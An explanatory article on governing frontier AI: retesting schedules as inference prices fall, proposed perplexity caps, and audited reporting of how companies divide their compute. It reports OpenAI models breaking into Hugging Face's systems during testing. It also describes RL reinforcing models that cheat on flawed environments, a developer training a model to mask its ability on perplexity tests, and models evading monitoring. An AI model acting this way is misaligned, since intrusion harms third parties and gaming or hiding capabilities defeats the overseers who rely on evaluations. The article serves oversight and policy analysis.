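Tests can be dangerous. Axios reported that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testers who give a capable model more time and better tools therefore need stronger containment. Very long tests are also hard to fit into release schedules. No Priors' host quoted Brown's view that the only true test of an agent on a very long task might be to run it for a year, by which time its developer would probably have replaced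 it.

### Falling prices and dates for retesting

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters if inference compute gets cheaper. At $10 per million tokens, an attack that takes 50 million tokens costs $500. If prices fall fiftyfold in a year, the same attack costs $10.

Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall range from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, with a median of fiftyfold. Ruiloba Portilla compared these with other estimates, including Scher's 82-fold a year for the price per million tokens. Because models need different numbers of tokens, Ruiloba Portilla instead estimated the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year.

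His results were sensitive to the method. When he gave more weight to the most precisely measured trends, the estimate rose to 32,000-fold a year, largely because o1 was so expensive to run. When he excluded the performance level that o1 affected, the estimate dropped to 27-fold.

The next table applies some of these rates to the $500 attack. The last column shows how soon the cost would reach $50, which might be the most a small-time criminal would spend.

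| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Months until the cost is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Ord's assumption in 2025) | $125 | 20 |
| 9-fold (Epoch AI, lowest) | $56 | 13 |
| 27-fold (Ruiloba Portilla, without the outlier) | $19 | 8 |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, median) | $10 | 7 |
| 73-fold (Ruiloba Portilla, median) | $7 | 6 |
| 900-fold (Epoch AI, highest) | $0.56 | 4 |

If an attack costs C today, an attacker can spend B, and prices fall r-fold each year, then:

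- months until the attack is affordable = 12 × ln(C / B) / ln(r)

Because the formula uses the logarithm of r, the dates vary much less than the rates. Epoch AI's highest rate is a hundred times its lowest, but it only moves the date from about 13 months away to about 4. A company can therefore choose a sensible date for retesting even though nobody knows the exact rate.

A release decision that relies on high running costs should include such a date. If a company decides in January that a $500 attack is too expensive for most criminals, that decision might be out of date by May at the highest rate and by August at the median. The company should test again before then, at the new prices and with the best supporting software available. It should test sooner if a new tool or training method makes the model much more capable.

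These estimates mostly track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and that model changes over time, so the price of any one model may fall more slowly. The developer of a closed model can keep its price high or withdraw it, and the cheaper route to the same attack may be a newer model, which needs its own test. The starting price also matters. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit averaged about $10, not $500, probably because many ended early and repeated input usually costs less than new text.

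Retesting offers less protection with an open model, since the developer cannot take back the parameters after a bad result. The developer would have to consider future prices before release. If prices fell fiftyfold each year, an attack that costs $500,000 today would cost $200 in two years, when people may still be using the model. Both that forecast and the assumption that the attack will stay expensive are uncertain.

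### A limit on how well models predict text

A different approach is to limit AI's general ability instead of testing for each danger. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies set shared limits using perplexity and other measurements. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed more broadly that companies agree on how far superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability) may surpass people.

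The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. To pass each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

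Perplexity is e raised to the power of log-perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's chart. It was about 2.5 for GPT-4 and about 2.1 for the later model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. Under a perplexity limit, companies would agree not to train models that scored below a set minimum.

Perplexity has two advantages over a compute threshold. If a company finds better data or training methods, it can make a stronger model with the same FLOP, but the model's perplexity should still reflect the improvement. A METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thought perplexity was much better than compute for this reason. A company can also measure perplexity straight after pre-training, before anybody has chosen a prompt, a set of tools or a token budget.

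Perplexity's independence from the token budget is also its main weakness as a measure of danger. It describes the pre-trained model, so it doesn't change when a user spends $10 million on a task instead of $10, or when a company adds RL.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that pre-training loss, another name for log-perplexity, was an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he had three objections to using it alone as a limit. The first was that it misses progress from RL. As 凤凰网科技 reported, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

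Kaplan's second objection was that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gave an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur in the test text.

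A developer could also hide a model's ability more subtly. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the test. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's result. An auditor could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether the hidden ability comes back. However, companies can have honest reasons to change how they split text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make results hard to compare.

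His third objection was that companies would put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. RL training uses environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring the attempts. If a model can get a high score by cheating, RL will reinforce the cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pre-training alone could therefore slow progress while making the remaining progress less safe.

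A cap might not slow progress enough, either. Ivanov concluded in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results for open models also applied to closed ones. Companies might also respond to a cap by spending more on RL and inference, which could speed up progress at a fixed perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues thought RL might already be able to turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems. They also warned that companies would keep discovering and stockpiling better pre-training methods. If a company broke the cap, or if the cap were relaxed, the company could use all of these methods at once and catch up quickly. They still supported a cap because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve.

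OpenAI had anticipated some of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, the problems Pachocki listed included that companies are hard to compare, that progress outside pre-training isn't counted, and that a loss figure is detached from tests that tell a company what to do. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quoted, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A regulator could therefore enforce a limit of 0.76 without knowing whether models at that level could attack a power grid.

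Kaplan suggested tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover much of what loss misses. But a capability score depends on the inference budget, so companies that adopt a common limit on that score would also have to agree on how many tokens each test allows.

### Tracking how companies divide their compute

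Anthropic had already proposed several public measures in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own current figures and planned to let independent evaluators check them from inside the company.

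Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a detailed way to measure the last of these. Their aim is to let companies slow down by moving compute away from making models more capable, and to let outsiders check that they have done so. The method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and, for inference, the model and the number of tokens.
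2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs could improve capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the results.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company that is not trying to slow down:

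| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Other customer service | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

The first two rows add up to 66% for capabilities. In a second example, with a deliberate slowdown, that share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

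This accounting captures the inference that a company uses to build better models. It counts generating attempts for RL, producing synthetic data and running coding agents that work on the next model as capabilities work. It also counts failed experiments, which a legal compute total for one finished model leaves out. Iterated distillation and amplification would therefore appear in the figures even if the company never released any of the models.

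The main difficulty is deciding which jobs improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would count all of a company's work. They prefer a narrower one that leaves companies compute for safety research and customers, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Dean and Larsen's definition would also count research that improves both safety and capabilities.

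A company under pressure could mislabel jobs or do the work on chips that another company owns. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies use such tactics, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. They recommend starting with the safety frameworks that California's law requires, then moving to a channel with stronger penalties for false reporting, such as financial disclosures.

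Percentages also need to come with total compute, because a company that cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20% but has 3.3 times as many chips does as much capabilities work as before. A company that has kept its chips can also switch them back to capabilities work at any time. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and compare it to the unused training methods that would build up under a perplexity cap.

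The disclosure would provide little information about dangerous use of a finished model. A customer's $10,000 hacking attempt would be counted under customer service, along with ordinary use. Finding out what that customer could achieve would still require testing the model at that budget.
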